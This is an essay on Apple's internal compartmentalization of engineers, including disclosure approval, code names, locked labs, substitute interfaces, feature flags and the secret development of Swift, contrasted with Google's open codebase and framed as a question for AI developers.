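# Apple's compartmentalized engineering teams and what they suggest for AI developers

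## Apple's internal secrecy and the open codebases it is compared with

Apple keeps secrets from its own engineers as well as from the public. Employees learn about an unreleased product only when their work requires it, so an engineer may not know that a project in the next building exists. This practice of dividing up secrets is called compartmentalization, and the rule behind it is known as *need to know*. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face a similar decision about how much to share internally. They hold secrets that competitors would pay for, but their researchers may work faster if they can see what colleagues have already tried.

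Google takes nearly the opposite approach, keeping most of its source code in one repository, a store of code and its history to which a company can grant or refuse access. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, a 2016 account by Google engineers, reports that every full-time engineer could read over 99% of the files. More than 25,000 developers shared the repository, which held about two billion lines of code. A Google engineer who wonders how another team handles payments can find and read the code within a minute, whereas an Apple engineer may not have permission to open it, or may not know that the other team is working on payments.

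Lashinsky (2012), in *This is how Apple keeps the secrets*, an excerpt from his book on Apple, described how the company's internal secrecy looks to employees. Carpenters put up new walls, doors and frosted windows, and employees' badges stop opening rooms that they used to open. Nobody explains the changes, and employees know better than to ask.

A monorepo is a single repository that holds the code of many teams. Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues (2018), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of a Monolithic Repository*, counted Google, Facebook and Microsoft among the large companies that had adopted one. Their definition requires that every engineer can view and search the code, that everyone works on the newest version, that projects build only from what the repository contains, and that all teams share one set of tools. Only the reading access matters for a comparison with Apple, and a company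 can grant that without a monorepo. Public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, for instance, sit in separate repositories that anyone can read. A company could also put everything in a monorepo and lock most of the folders, although Google's engineers thought the model a poor fit for firms whose groups hide large parts of their code from each other. *Open codebase* is therefore the more exact term, meaning company code that most of the company's engineers may read by default, in however many repositories, even though it isn't published to the world.

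### What reading access gives and what it exposes

Engineers who can read other teams' code can reuse it. When a program fails because of a fault in that code, they can find the fault faster and propose a correction, which the code's owners must still approve. One person can also change everything that depends on a piece of code at once. A Google developer, for example, can rename a function across thousands of files in a single step. When Google's compiler team, which maintains the programs that turn source code into runnable software, finds a mistake, it can search the whole codebase for other instances. The team also used nightly tests of all the code to tune its default settings, and between 2014 and 2015 it more than halved the processor time that Google's Java programs spent clearing unused memory.

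Jaspan and colleagues surveyed 1,902 randomly chosen Google engineers and received 869 replies. The respondents strongly preferred Google's single shared codebase, mainly because they could see all the code and because it simplified managing dependencies, the other pieces of code that a program relies on. Logs from 2016 confirmed that engineers read code far from their own part of the company, often to find examples of how others had used a piece of software. However, everyone surveyed had chosen to work at Google, and the early questions drew attention to searching and editing the whole codebase, which may have influenced later answers. The respondents also named advantages of separate repositories, including stability and better control over access. Openness also caused problems at Google, where some teams stopped writing documentation because colleagues could read the code instead. Those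 colleagues then came to rely on details that the teams had never meant to support.

The larger cost is that one account can copy a great deal. Anyone who can read 99% of a company's files, or who steals the password of someone who can, has 99% of the files to take. Google's engineers could restrict individual files, including those with business-critical algorithms, and the system logged every read. A log helps an investigator after a theft more than it prevents one. (The restricted part need not be small in absolute terms, either: 1% of Google's billion files would be ten million.)

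*Criminal Complaint* (Proudfoot, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes a hardware engineer on Apple's secret car project whom prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets. In one confidential database, the engineer's account generated 3,390 rows of logged activity over two days in April 2018, compared with 1,484 in the nine months to the end of March. The rows count activity rather than files, so they are a better measure of how fast he worked than of how much Apple lost. His access covered only one project's databases. In an open codebase, he could have reached nearly every team's code in the same two days.

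### Apple's reasons

In April 2018, the Los Angeles Times (2018) printed the full text of an internal memo in which Apple warned employees against leaking. Apple told them that news of a coming product can reduce sales of both that product and the current one, and give rivals more time to respond. Greg Joswiak, a marketing executive, added that Apple wanted to tell customers itself why a product was good, rather than have someone else do it poorly.

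Lashinsky's interviewees talked more about publicity. Bob Borchers, who worked on marketing the early iPhone, recalled the head of security telling new employees at a briefing that the press coverage of a surprise launch was worth millions of dollars. Phil Schiller, who then ran product marketing, liked to compare a launch to a blockbuster film's opening weekend. A former executive from his department remembered him drawing the spike "over and over".

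The size of these effects is harder to judge. Apple blamed weaker iPhone 4 sales in the summer of 2011 on expectations of a new iPhone, but it was explaining its own results. Lashinsky also cited the computer maker Hewlett-Packard as a warning. In 2011 it announced an ill-defined cloud service months early, and then a sale of its personal computer business, which brought in nearly a third of its revenue. He judged the damage to that business immense. But Hewlett-Packard's mistake was announcing too early, which a company can avoid without hiding anything from its own engineers.

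All of Apple's stated reasons for secrecy concern the months before a launch. Once a product is on sale, its existence, price and features are public, and keeping them secret beforehand has lost most of its value.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Nearly every technology company hides its plans from outsiders. In 2018, the Los Angeles Times described Google and Facebook as fairly open with staff about their plans, though both closely watched outside communications and sometimes fired people who leaked. Apple differs in that it also hides employees' work from one another, a practice Lashinsky called internal secrecy. He thought staff found this harder to accept than secrecy toward outsiders, because the information is kept from colleagues who also want the product to succeed.

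The usual justification is that each additional person who knows a secret could reveal it. In an example from Apple's 2018 memo, hundreds of software engineers attended a confidential meeting about the company's software plans, thousands more received details of it, and one employee passed them to a reporter. A smaller audience would have lowered the risk. But Apple was willing to tell thousands of people, so "need to know" can cover a large group when the work requires it.

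Former employees gave Lashinsky other explanations for the secrecy that have little to do with leaks. People who cannot see another team's work cannot interfere with it, and they have more time for their own. Below a certain rank, employees know too little to play office politics. Apple also sometimes kept teams apart because they were competing with each other without knowing it. These are claims about productivity, and interviews cannot settle them because nobody ran the same teams without the secrecy.

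In *Business Conduct* (2010), the policy that binds all employees, Apple told them to share confidential information only on a need-to-know basis, "even within Apple". To apply this rule, Apple records who is *disclosed* on each secret project, its word for employees it has formally told about that project.

### From Steve Jobs to John Ternus

Steve Jobs, who co-founded Apple and ran it until 2011, said he borrowed his habit of not discussing the company's inner workings from Walt Disney. Disney believed that too much attention to what happened backstage would spoil the magic for the public, and in the 1960s his company numbered its internal memos about a planned Florida theme park so it could trace them. Jon Rubinstein, then Apple's senior hardware executive, told *Business Week* in 2000, "We have cells, like a terrorist organization." By 2009, according to a former employee cited in MacRumors'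 *New York Times Reports on Apple's Obsession With Secrecy*, staff in some rooms were covering devices with black cloaks while working on them and switching on a red warning light whenever they took the cloaks off.

Tim Cook, who succeeded Jobs, pledged in 2012 to double down on secrecy. The written rule lasted through his tenure, and in *Business Conduct* (2025) Apple still tells employees to share confidential information among themselves only when necessary. In April 2026 Apple (2026) announced that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would become chief executive and Cook executive chairman. Ternus took over on 1 September, as Christoffel reported in *John Ternus just revealed his priorities in first introduction as Apple CEO* (2026). Three months is too short to show whether he will handle secrecy differently.

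### How far to trust the evidence

Much of what outsiders know about Apple's internal practice comes from former employees, who speak selectively. A regional director of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) approved a settlement in which Apple agreed not to maintain any rule that defined confidential information as "anything not explicitly, publicly, or purposefully disclosed by Apple". An engineer who took that definition literally could have described almost nothing about the job. The NLRB's docket dates the original charge to October 2021 and the settlement to April 2025. The change applies to employees nationwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal* (2025).

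Apple's revised rules let staff discuss wages, hours and working conditions, but product secrets remain confidential. The settlement did not decide whether the old rules were lawful. Later in 2025, the board dropped separate allegations about Apple's confidentiality rules and an email from Cook (Engadget, *US labor board drops allegation that Apple's CEO violated employees' rights*, 2025). So the people who talk to reporters are still unusual in being willing to take some risk, and they often speak on condition of anonymity.

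Compartmentalization also limits what these witnesses know. Former employees can describe the restrictions on their own projects but know about other projects only secondhand. Lashinsky repeated a story that plain-clothes security agents listen for loose talk in a restaurant beside the campus. He remarked that it made no difference whether the story was true, because employees repeated it and behaved accordingly, but its truth does matter to anyone trying to establish what Apple actually does.

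Court filings are more exact. Proudfoot gave dates, numbers of people and the steps by which an employee gained access, all under oath. But the FBI relied heavily on interviews and on records from Apple, the alleged victim. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to guard it, so Apple had an interest in making its precautions sound strict. Proudfoot also wrote to establish probable cause for a criminal charge, and said he had left out facts he did not need for that purpose. A second filing, the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* of Weibao Wang, also concerns Apple's work on self-driving technology. The filings describe one unusual project in detail but do not directly show how Apple treats the iPhone's code.

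Apple's own documents are good evidence of its rules and stated motives, but weaker evidence of daily practice, since managers may apply a policy loosely. The 2018 memo was also meant to frighten potential leakers, so Apple had a reason to exaggerate how reliably it catches them.

Much of this evidence is also old. Rubinstein's remark dates from 2000, the account of the cloaks and warning lights from 2009, and Lashinsky's interviews from 2012 or before. Google's repository statistics date from 2015, and the logs of what its engineers read from 2016. Comparisons of the two companies therefore tend to set Apple under Jobs beside Google several years later. The account of the cloaks is also third-hand, because MacRumors was summarising a newspaper article that relied on one former employee for this point.

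## How employees are admitted to a secret project

Lashinsky found that Apple hired many people into "dummy positions" and explained the actual work only after they had joined. One former engineer, previously a graduate student, knew only that the job had something to do with the iPod. Other recruits knew what they would be working on but could not say. Borchers, the iPhone marketer, remembered that when new employees introduced themselves around a table on their first day, about half could not tell the others what their jobs were.

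Apple was just as guarded when it recruited from its own staff. In 2004 Jobs asked Scott Forstall, a software executive, to form a team to design what became the iPhone's user interface. Forstall testified about the recruiting in 2012, during Apple's patent trial against Samsung. Jobs let him choose only current Apple employees and did not let him tell them what they would be building (TechRadar, *iOS chief Scott Forstall lifts lid on secret iPhone 'Project Purple'*). Forstall therefore told candidates that the project was too secret to describe and would take up their nights and weekends for a couple of years (Fortune, *19 incredible Apple secrets revealed in court*, 2012), so they had to decide largely based on who was asking.

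New employees hear the secrecy rules on their first day, at a security briefing during a half-day orientation. They learn why Apple values surprise and that it fires people who reveal its secrets, even by accident. Lashinsky's interviewees said that teams still withheld information from new members until they had earned their manager's trust.

### Agreements and training

Court filings show that two engineers on Apple's car project attended secrecy training soon after starting work. Xiaolang Zhang, the hardware engineer in Proudfoot's affidavit, signed an intellectual property agreement on 28 October 2015, started on 7 December and attended the training on 9 December. Weibao Wang, a software engineer, signed his agreement on 15 December 2015, started on 7 March 2016 and attended the training on 23 March, according to the US Department of Justice.

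Apple requires all corporate employees to sign an agreement before they start work. It forbids them to use or share Apple's intellectual property without the company's consent. Recruits are therefore bound to secrecy before they learn anything confidential.

Employees attend a separate, in-person secrecy training for each project. They learn to share project information only with people Apple has "disclosed", or cleared to know about the project, which excludes their families. Confirming information to an outsider is also an offence, so an engineer who nods when a friend guesses correctly could lose the job. The training also covers rules for storing and sending documents. Employees also take a yearly business conduct course, which lists as confidential unannounced designs and features, schedules, staffing, marketing and financial information, and the code names themselves.

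Wang attended the training 16 days after he joined the project. The indictment does not give the date he received access, so he may have spent those days waiting for it or working on the project untrained.

Some projects require employees to make further promises of secrecy. A former senior executive told Lashinsky about a team that worked behind extra doors and special locks and signed additional agreements not to discuss the project with anyone, including their spouses and children. But managers did not always enforce such secrecy. Richard Williamson, who worked on the first iPhone's software, carried one of the phones long before the launch. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Kenneth Kocienda and Richard Williamson, part 2* (2017), he said that his young children had played with it, that he had not hidden it from his wife, and that he thought Forstall knew.

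### Who approves disclosure

Signing the agreement does not entitle an engineer to learn about any particular project. On the car project, an engineer needed a sponsor who was already "disclosed", meaning that Apple had let them in on the project. The sponsor filed a request with a business reason in an internal software tool, and an administrator approved or refused it. The training warned disclosed employees that they could not disclose others at will, so a sponsor had to wait for approval before telling a colleague anything about the project.

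The tool also recorded every disclosure, so after a leak Apple could start its investigation with a list of the people who were allowed to know.

Proudfoot did not say who the administrators were or how often they refused a request, so it is hard to tell how strict the process was. If administrators approved nearly everything, the sponsor effectively decided who was admitted, and the tool mostly kept the list up to date.

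Disclosure let an engineer discuss the project with other disclosed employees and receive particular documents about it. Employees had to request access to the project's databases of technical files separately, unless Apple had designated them *core employees*, meaning disclosed employees with the fuller access that project work requires. Zhang was a core employee because he worked on the car full time in the research and development organization. A lawyer reviewing one of the project's contracts, by contrast, might need disclosure but not circuit diagrams.

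### How many people knew about the car

The most quoted figures come from the criminal complaint against Jizhong Chen, another engineer whom prosecutors accused of stealing secrets from the car project. Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Cracking the Code of Apple's Notorious Secrecy Efforts*, reported that about 5,000 of Apple's 140,000 employees, or 3.6%, were disclosed on the project. About 1,200 of them, or 0.9% of the company, were core employees. According to passages of the complaint quoted by Business Insider, the core employees could enter the project's building. Apple left the project off the building's listing, so only disclosed employees knew the car was being worked on there.

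Proudfoot's affidavit, sworn six months earlier, gives a similar count of disclosed employees but measures a different group within it.

| Filing | Disclosed employees | Share of workforce | Smaller group | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang complaint, July 2018 (Proudfoot) | about 5,000 of more than 135,000 | 3.7% | about 2,700 with access to at least one project database | 2.0% |
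| Chen complaint, January 2019 (Pressman and Lashinsky) | about 5,000 of 140,000 | 3.6% | about 1,200 core employees | 0.9% |

The drop from 3.7% to 3.6% comes entirely from the larger workforce in the second filing. The last two columns do not necessarily show that Apple shrank the core group. The Week (2018) described the 2,700 people with database access as core employees, which would mean a cut of more than half within months, but the affidavit does not equate the two groups. Core employees got into the databases without a separate request, while other disclosed employees could apply. If there were already about 1,200 core employees in 2018, around 1,500 other people had access because they had asked for it and Apple had agreed.

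The indictment of Wang repeats the figures of 5,000 and 2,700 for around April 2018. It probably adds little independent support, since the numbers in all three filings likely came from Apple.

These percentages make the project look more closed than it was. Apple's workforce includes retail staff, few of whom would have had any reason to know about a car, so the share among engineers must have been higher. The database figure matters more for theft, because a person with database access can leave with the designs rather than just leak the project's existence.

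### Code names and partial views

Even disclosed employees may see only part of a product. The most detailed description comes from Terry Lambert's Quora answer, *What was it like working on the original iPhone project*. Lambert worked at Apple from 2003 to 2010, according to 9to5Mac. He specialised in the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs.

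Lambert described admission to a secret project as being "read in". An engineer joining the iPhone project had to sign one non-disclosure agreement before seeing a second, which contained the project's code name, Purple. Apple was thus protecting the code name as well as the product. A code name doesn't describe the product, but someone who knows it can recognise it in a file name or an overheard conversation and use it to sound like an insider.

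Apple also gave different groups different code names for the same project. Two engineers could be working on the same product without realising it, and even if they guessed, they might not be allowed to discuss it. Separate names would also help Apple trace a leak to the group whose code name appeared in it, although Lambert did not mention that purpose.

Lambert's own work shows that an engineer could contribute without seeing the secret device. Apple brought him in to find faults in the kernel while it was getting the software to run on new hardware. He debugged remotely, using one computer to examine the software running on a second device connected to it. He saw only the computer in front of him, though he could tell that the other device's processor used the ARM design, which is common in phones. He also remembered the black coverings on secret equipment, which employees pretended not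 to see. Even after he was formally admitted, he did not really see the shape of the phone, because the early prototypes were parts mounted on sheets of plexiglass.

Other employees had different gaps in their knowledge. Ken Kocienda, who wrote the first iPhone's keyboard software, knew the phone as Purple and learned its public name while sitting in the audience at the launch in January 2007, according to The Loop's *Ken Kocienda, on the process of crafting the very first iPhone keyboard* (2018). Lashinsky said in *Keeping Company Secrets*, a May 2012 talk at Stanford, that he had spoken to fairly senior iPhone hardware engineers who did not know what the user interface would look like until launch day. Apple employees often gathered in the company cafeteria to watch launches on closed-circuit television, and some were seeing for the first time the whole of a product they had worked on.

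Lambert is one witness, and the news sites that repeated his story did not confirm it independently. Apple's use of code names, at least, is also documented in a contract. Hughes (2014), in *Inside Apple's secret confidentiality agreements*, described the terms Apple imposed on GT Advanced Technologies, a sapphire supplier. A judge unsealed those terms when the supplier went bankrupt. The supplier had to call the work Project Onyx and use a code name for Apple itself. It also had to track confidential materials, guard its buildings around the clock and let Apple audit it at any time. Each leak about a future product could cost it $50 million.

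Lambert doubted that the code names hid much. He said that any employee who cared could work out what a secret project was, which he called "trivially easy", though he would not explain how. If he was right, the system did more to stop employees from talking about projects than from finding out about them.

### Rooms, badges and meetings

An engineer who joins a secret project at Apple gets a badge that opens doors closed to most colleagues. Some lead to what employees call lockdown rooms, which may have no windows. No information is supposed to enter or leave these rooms without a reason. Lambert gained access to a "secret lab" inside the main lab, and an engineer's badge could open the main lab but not the secret one. The iPhone software team started on a single floor with cameras and badge readers, and team members sometimes had to show their badges five or six times, according to Forstall's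 account in BGR.

Access depends on an employee's work, not rank, so employees can sometimes enter rooms that their own managers cannot. Those managers have to supervise people without seeing everything they do. Some restrictions are permanent rather than tied to a particular project. For example, few employees had ever been inside Apple's industrial design lab.

Apple also made it hard to work out who did what. According to Lashinsky, the company had no organization charts because it believed employees did not need them and outsiders should not have them. After *Fortune* printed its own version in 2011, visitors reported that employees were nervous about being seen with a copy on their desks. Staff did have an electronic directory that listed each colleague's name, group, manager, location and contact details. An engineer could use it to find a particular person, but it would have been much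 less useful for finding out which team was building a particular feature.

Before anyone mentions a secret project in a meeting, they must make sure that everyone in the room is disclosed on it. Asking directly would give the project away, so two engineers who suspect that they are working on the same thing have to approach the subject indirectly, in what Lashinsky called an "awkward kabuki dance", until each is confident that the other already knows. The disclosure tool could show them who is disclosed if any employee could look up a colleague in it, but Proudfoot did not say whether they could.

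### When a project needs someone outside the list

A team that needs an outsider's help can sponsor that person for disclosure, which adds them to the list. It can also ask for help without explaining why. Kocienda, for example, got permission from two levels of management to question Apple's text-entry experts, on condition that he did not tell them why he was asking.

Neither method helps much when an outsider has to work on the product itself. Lambert joined the iPhone project late, and colleagues let him in informally before Apple formally admitted him, because he was good at debugging kernels and the new phone needed a lot of it. He explained that shipping the product mattered more than being too strict about secrecy, and that "at some point you just have to wing it". A count of formally admitted employees at that stage would not have included him.

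It is unclear whether managers authorised such exceptions or simply tolerated them. Lambert still worked under some of the usual precautions, since he could not see the device he was debugging. The formal process probably also became harder to follow as the launch approached, when the team could less easily wait a few days for an approval.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Recent lawsuits suggest that Apple still uses code names and need-to-know markings, though no recent account describes the disclosure process in as much detail as Proudfoot's affidavit. In a complaint against Di Liu, a former employee, Apple (2025) said that the files he copied had confidential product code names in their titles. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they had stolen trade secrets. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI hires 400 ex-Apple staff, now Apple sues over stolen secrets*,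 that complaint refers to an internal document marked "Need to Know" and alleges that an interviewer for OpenAI used Apple's code names to ask job candidates about unreleased products. These are allegations, but Apple would have little reason to invent the labels on its own documents. The complaints do not show whether Apple still requires a sponsor and an administrator, or whether it now approves more people.

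Ending an employee's access may have become harder. When Zhang resigned in April 2018, Apple disabled his badge and network access right after the meeting. By 2026, some former employees could still open confidential files long after leaving, because Apple had encouraged staff to mix their personal and work accounts on iCloud, its online storage service. *Apple's secrecy efforts partly undermined by lax work iCloud policy* (Mendes, 2026) summarises a report on this by the news site The Information.

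Employees also still seem to work around the formal rules when they need help. *Apple is getting this wrong*, OpenAI's public reply to the lawsuit, reproduces messages in which Apple employees ask a former colleague, Chang Liu, an engineer who left on 22 January 2026, to help them find files they needed for their work. OpenAI chose which messages to publish and has an interest in making Apple look careless, but the request resembles what Lambert described on the first iPhone, when a team short of help turned to someone who was not on the list.

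## How code for unreleased products is separated and assembled

Outsiders know much less about who can read Apple's source code than about who can enter its locked rooms. The filings on the car project give the number of people who could open its databases of technical files, but they do not show who could read the iPhone's code. The most direct statement about code access is Taro's *Aloof teammates, disorganized code* (2021), an anonymous review by a software engineering intern. The intern wrote that each employee had clearance for only one or two codebases related to their project and could not look at other teams' code for examples. Most technical group chats were also private, according to the intern, so an intern with a basic question had to wait for a busy teammate.

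This is weak evidence. The intern worked remotely and disliked nearly everything about the job, and Apple may give interns less access than permanent staff.

Nitin Ganatra, who managed engineers working on the first iPhone's apps, remembered a more open arrangement inside that project. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Nitin Ganatra* (2018), he described a "rule of three" for reusing code. An engineer could copy code from a nearby app unless this would be the third place to use it, in which case the team discussed moving the code into a framework, a shared package that several apps can call. Too many copies meant fixing the same fault several times, but a framework that held everything would become large and slow to start.

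Engineers could follow that rule only if they could read the code of neighbouring apps. Ganatra's account and the intern's could both be true, because Apple may restrict access by project and let people inside a project read its code freely. The two accounts also describe periods some fifteen years apart, and it remains unclear how finely Apple divides its code today.

### Working from an interface

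Companies commonly divide code among teams, even when everyone can read all of it. Suppose one team writes a phone's contacts software and another writes the messaging app, which should show a sender's name instead of a number. The contacts team publishes an interface, a list of the functions that other programs may call, such as one that takes a phone number and returns a name. The team also supplies a compiled component, which a computer can run but a person can barely read.

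A messaging engineer who has the interface and the compiled component can write the call, run the app and check that the right names appear, without needing to see the contacts team's source code. Outside developers write iPhone apps in much the same way, calling Apple's frameworks without seeing most of the code behind them.

The arrangement works less well when something goes wrong. If the function returns the wrong name for some foreign numbers, the messaging engineer can work out which numbers fail but not why. The engineer then has to report the fault and wait, or write a workaround that may break once the contacts team fixes the function. In an open codebase like Google's, the engineer could read the contacts code instead. An engineer without the source is also stuck if the interface lacks a function the app needs. Engineers also can't call an interface they don't know exists.

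Apple can also give a team the source code of a single component. While developing the iPhone, it ran two competing projects. iPhone in Canada's *2005 iPhone Prototype Included Tablet-Sized ‘Skankphone’ to Prevent Leaks* describes P1 as an attempt to turn the iPod, including its click wheel, into a phone, and P2 as the touchscreen phone. Ganatra's group, on P2, wrote its address book in plain C, a programming language that most systems support, so that the P1 team could recompile it for its own device. Using C also kept the component small, which helped because the P2 team did not yet know how much memory its phone would have.

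P1 would not have to write its own contacts software, and P2 would get a component that had already shipped in one product. But in early 2006 Apple made the touchscreen phone its main plan again, and the iPod phone never went on sale. The episode still shows that Apple could share useful code between rival teams without giving either team the other's whole product.

### Building the operating system

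Apple eventually has to combine the code from all these teams' projects into a *build*, a runnable version of the software. A build system takes each project's source code and a description of how its parts fit together, and produces apps and libraries that a device can run. It has to build them in the right order, since the messaging app cannot be completed until the contacts component is available. According to *The Next Chapter in Swift Build Technologies*, Apple builds its operating systems with the same engine it supplies to outside developers in Xcode, its programming tool.

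Apple's job notices indicate how centralised the process is. *Production Builds Software Engineer* describes a production system that thousands of engineers use, with "interdependent projects" at every level of an operating system. The team covers software for the iPhone, Mac, Watch, TV and Vision headset, and also firmware, the low-level software stored in a device's components. *Distributed Build Systems Engineer* describes a build service for the entire Software Engineering organization.

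Some of the work happens before code reaches the central system. An applications group advertised for someone to run its own continuous integration (automatically building and testing software as engineers change it) and then work with Apple's build teams on releases, according to Apple's *Software Development Build Engineer, Apps Engineering*. Another group, CoreOS Operations, integrates and checks nearly a quarter of all changes that go into operating system releases, according to Apple's *Software Integration Engineer, CoreOS*.

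Apple does not explain in these notices who may read which code. A central build service needs the source of every project it compiles, but a machine can fetch that source without any employee opening it. The people who repair failed builds probably need more access. For the production builds job, Apple wanted experience debugging unfamiliar codebases. Apple's *Software Build Engineer* lists duties including helping development teams configure their code and fixing faults that appear when projects are combined. An engineer who does this for a secret feature would probably learn something about it.

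### Testing a product that most people cannot see

Components that work separately may fail together, so somebody has to use the assembled system. On the first iPhone, the engineers did much of this testing themselves. In his interview with the Computer History Museum, Kocienda offered a "wild guess" of 25 software engineers to three, four or five dedicated testers. Henri Lamiraux, who managed Williamson and reported to Forstall, kept installing new versions and using them as a customer would. Williamson said the secrecy did not hinder him, because he spent nearly all his time with people who already knew about the phone.

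Apple wanted some people on the iPhone project to test the phone's hardware without seeing its touchscreen interface, so it gave them different software. Andy Grignon, a senior manager on the iPhone, told *Fast Company* that the team made two user interfaces. Jobs decided who could see the real one. Everyone else used an ugly substitute with red buttons and boxes, known as SkankPhone, which could make calls and send texts.

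The Next Web's *A look at the Apple ‘Skankphone’, built before the original iPhone release* (2014) includes screenshots from an eBay listing that show the SkankPhone software on what appeared to be an early prototype. The software gave access to many of the phone's functions without hinting at the final design. Its home screen displayed joke slogans, including one welcoming users to the "Newton MessagePad 3000", a reference to Apple's old handheld computer. An engineer could therefore check whether a call connected without learning how a customer would place it. SkankPhone's users still knew that Apple was making a phone, and the software did not hide this.

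Forstall's software developers initially had the interface but no phone to run it on. They built a simulator on a powerful Mac, then looked for the slowest Mac they could find because the fast one hid performance problems. Their first real hardware was a circuit board with a modem, antenna and display attached, which took up half a table.

The engineers' recollections contradict The Next Web's description of the hardware and software teams as completely isolated from each other. *Apple's "Skankphone" Was the iPhone's Ugly Twin Brother* reproduces a passage from *Fast Company* in which Ganatra recalled running between rooms as a translator. He looked at the real interface, then sketched its rough proportions on a whiteboard for engineers who were not allowed to see it. To track down some faults, Grignon had to seat two of his engineers side by side with a curtain between them, one using the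 full iPhone and the other SkankPhone. Apple eventually let more engineers see the real interface.

The details about the curtain and the whiteboard come from a single oral history published years later, and the websites that retold it add no independent support. The eBay screenshots are evidence that the substitute interface existed. None of this shows how common such arrangements were on later products.

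### Switching features off

A second interface takes work to write and maintain. More recently, Apple has put new features in the software and switched them off for people who should not use them yet. Apple first adopted this method widely to improve quality, according to a November 2019 Bloomberg report by Mark Gurman that TechCentral republished.

The trouble had come from daily builds of iOS 13, that year's iPhone software. Some teams added features every day without testing them fully, while others contributed changes weekly. The combined software became so unreliable that some testers went days without a usable version and lost track of what worked. In response, Apple switched off unfinished features by default and gave testers a settings menu, called Flags, where they could turn on one feature at a time and see what it broke.

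By 2021 Apple seems to have used such switches for secrecy as well. Espósito reported in *Apple doubles down on secrecy* that files in the first test release of iOS 15 linked each major new feature to a "disclosure requirement". To run an internal version of the system, employees first had to install a profile, a small settings file that determined which new features they saw. Apple could therefore show two engineers different features in the same build without writing a second interface.

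The label in the files is good evidence that Apple tied features to disclosure, but weaker evidence of how strictly the company applied the rule. Espósito did not quote anyone who had used the system.

Hiding features in this way works against the original purpose of the switches, because an engineer whose profile keeps a new feature off cannot easily discover that an app crashes when it is on. Each independent switch also doubles the number of possible versions, so ten switches allow 1,024 combinations. Apple can limit the problem by testing only a few combinations, but somebody still has to run the system with every feature on.

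### Swift, a secret programming language

Apple had to hide Swift, a new programming language, from many of the engineers who were meant to use it. Before the company announced Swift in June 2014, most of its app developers, inside and outside Apple, wrote in an older language, Objective-C. Chris Lattner, who created Swift, gave a long account of its development in Accidental Tech Podcast's *Episode 205* (2017), recorded just after he left the company. He added details in *Chris Lattner on the origins of Swift* (2019).

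At first there was little of Swift to hide. According to VentureBeat's *Inside the development of Swift*, Lattner started working on it on nights and weekends in July 2010. He discussed it at a whiteboard with Bertrand Serlet, then Apple's head of software, and soon with the engineer Dave Zarzycki. They called the language Shiny.

Around April 2011, some nine months after Lattner had started Swift, Apple's management agreed to bring in a few more people. They were the first programming language experts besides Lattner to examine the design critically. Their feedback was harsh, and Lattner thought they were right. For example, Swift still had no system for generics, which let programmers write a piece of code once and use it with many types of data. Doug Gregor, one of the people who joined, knew how to design one.

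Lattner continued to make his case in very small meetings. Apple's executives committed to Swift only after the company's developer conference in June 2013, and the developer tools team learned of it then. The team had about a year to prepare the surrounding tools, such as a Swift debugger. iMore's *Swift* reports that technical writers joined the weekly design meetings and that an internal group at Apple tried out the language. The announcement still surprised most of Apple's software engineers.

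Meanwhile, Lattner's team kept adding features from their work on Swift to Objective-C, where colleagues could see them without knowing the reason for them. One was automatic reference counting, in which the compiler inserts the instructions that free memory a program no longer needs. Objective-C programmers benefited at once, and Apple could test the idea before Swift depended on it. Another feature, a shorter way of writing lists and similar data, took little effort and kept developers satisfied while the team concentrated on Swift.

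To other Apple engineers, these choices looked like a "random walk". They asked why the compiler team was ignoring improvements they wanted more, but Lattner could not tell them the one fact that explained the team's priorities.

The secrecy also meant that most Apple teams could not plan to use Swift or try it on their own code before the announcement. But secrecy does not explain why many still weren't using Swift in January 2017. By then Apple had used Swift in the Mac's Dock and the iPhone's Music app, but its framework engineers were still waiting for a stable binary interface, the conventions that let separately compiled components call one another. Until those conventions stopped changing, a framework compiled with one version of Swift might not work with an app compiled with another. Some frameworks also had to support older Mac apps that relied on a version of the Objective-C runtime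 that Swift did not yet support. A framework team that had known about Swift in 2012 would have faced the same obstacles, though it might have pushed for solutions sooner.

Wider access might also have improved the design. Swift changed dramatically between its announcement and its first full release, as Lattner's team learned how people used it. A framework team outside the core Swift group later designed Codable, a feature for converting data to and from standard formats. Lattner's evidence suggests that keeping the group small delayed some useful criticism, but he did not say that it delayed the language itself.

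His account is easier to check than most recollections of Apple because the company included the history of changes when it published Swift's source code in December 2015. Outsiders can see from that history when much of the work took place, but not who had heard about the project without contributing code.

### What a complete build contains

Apple can keep two projects in separate repositories and deny each team access to the other's source code, but both projects go into the same operating system, so anyone with the complete build has both in compiled form. Compiled code is hard to read, but it often contains feature names, images and interface text that anyone with the files can search for.

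A feature that is switched off remains in the software. Espósito found the disclosure labels in a test release that Apple had distributed to outside developers. Apple could leave secret components out of most internal builds, but then most engineers would be testing a different system from the one customers will use, and they would find faults between old and new parts late. When an entire build of iOS 14 leaked in 2020, months before Apple announced it, outsiders could examine the work of many teams without access to any of their repositories.

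## What has leaked or been stolen despite the restrictions

Apple's plans had leaked through its software before the iOS 14 build. In September 2017, four days before Apple was due to announce its new iPhones, an employee sent two news sites a link to the finished version of iOS 11, which contained details of the iPhone X and a new Apple Watch. *Apple's needless cult of secrecy*, in The Outline, called it Apple's biggest product leak since an employee left a prototype iPhone 4 in a bar in 2010.

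Apple lost a surprise that would have lasted only four more days. Copied source code and design files can do harm for longer, because a rival or a hacker can still use them after the product goes on sale. Employees who leave also take know-how, which Apple cannot get back and often cannot legally keep from a new employer. Apple has lost all three kinds of information, and its restrictions protect some better than others.

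### News of unreleased products

Some leaks are accidental. Earlier in the summer of 2017, Apple had published software for its HomePod speaker, apparently by mistake, and outside developers found signs of the new iPhone in it. The iOS 11 leak was deliberate, and Apple identified the employee responsible within days and fired them, according to the company's 2018 memo against leaking, reprinted in Fortune's *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018).

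In the memo, Apple said it caught 29 leakers in 2017, 12 of whom were arrested. They included employees, contractors and people working for its suppliers. Apple did not say how many of the 12 were convicted or how many leaks it failed to trace. The number caught could rise because more people leaked or because investigators improved, so the figure of 29 is weak evidence of whether the restrictions were working. Apple also claimed to be catching people faster than before, but gave no times.

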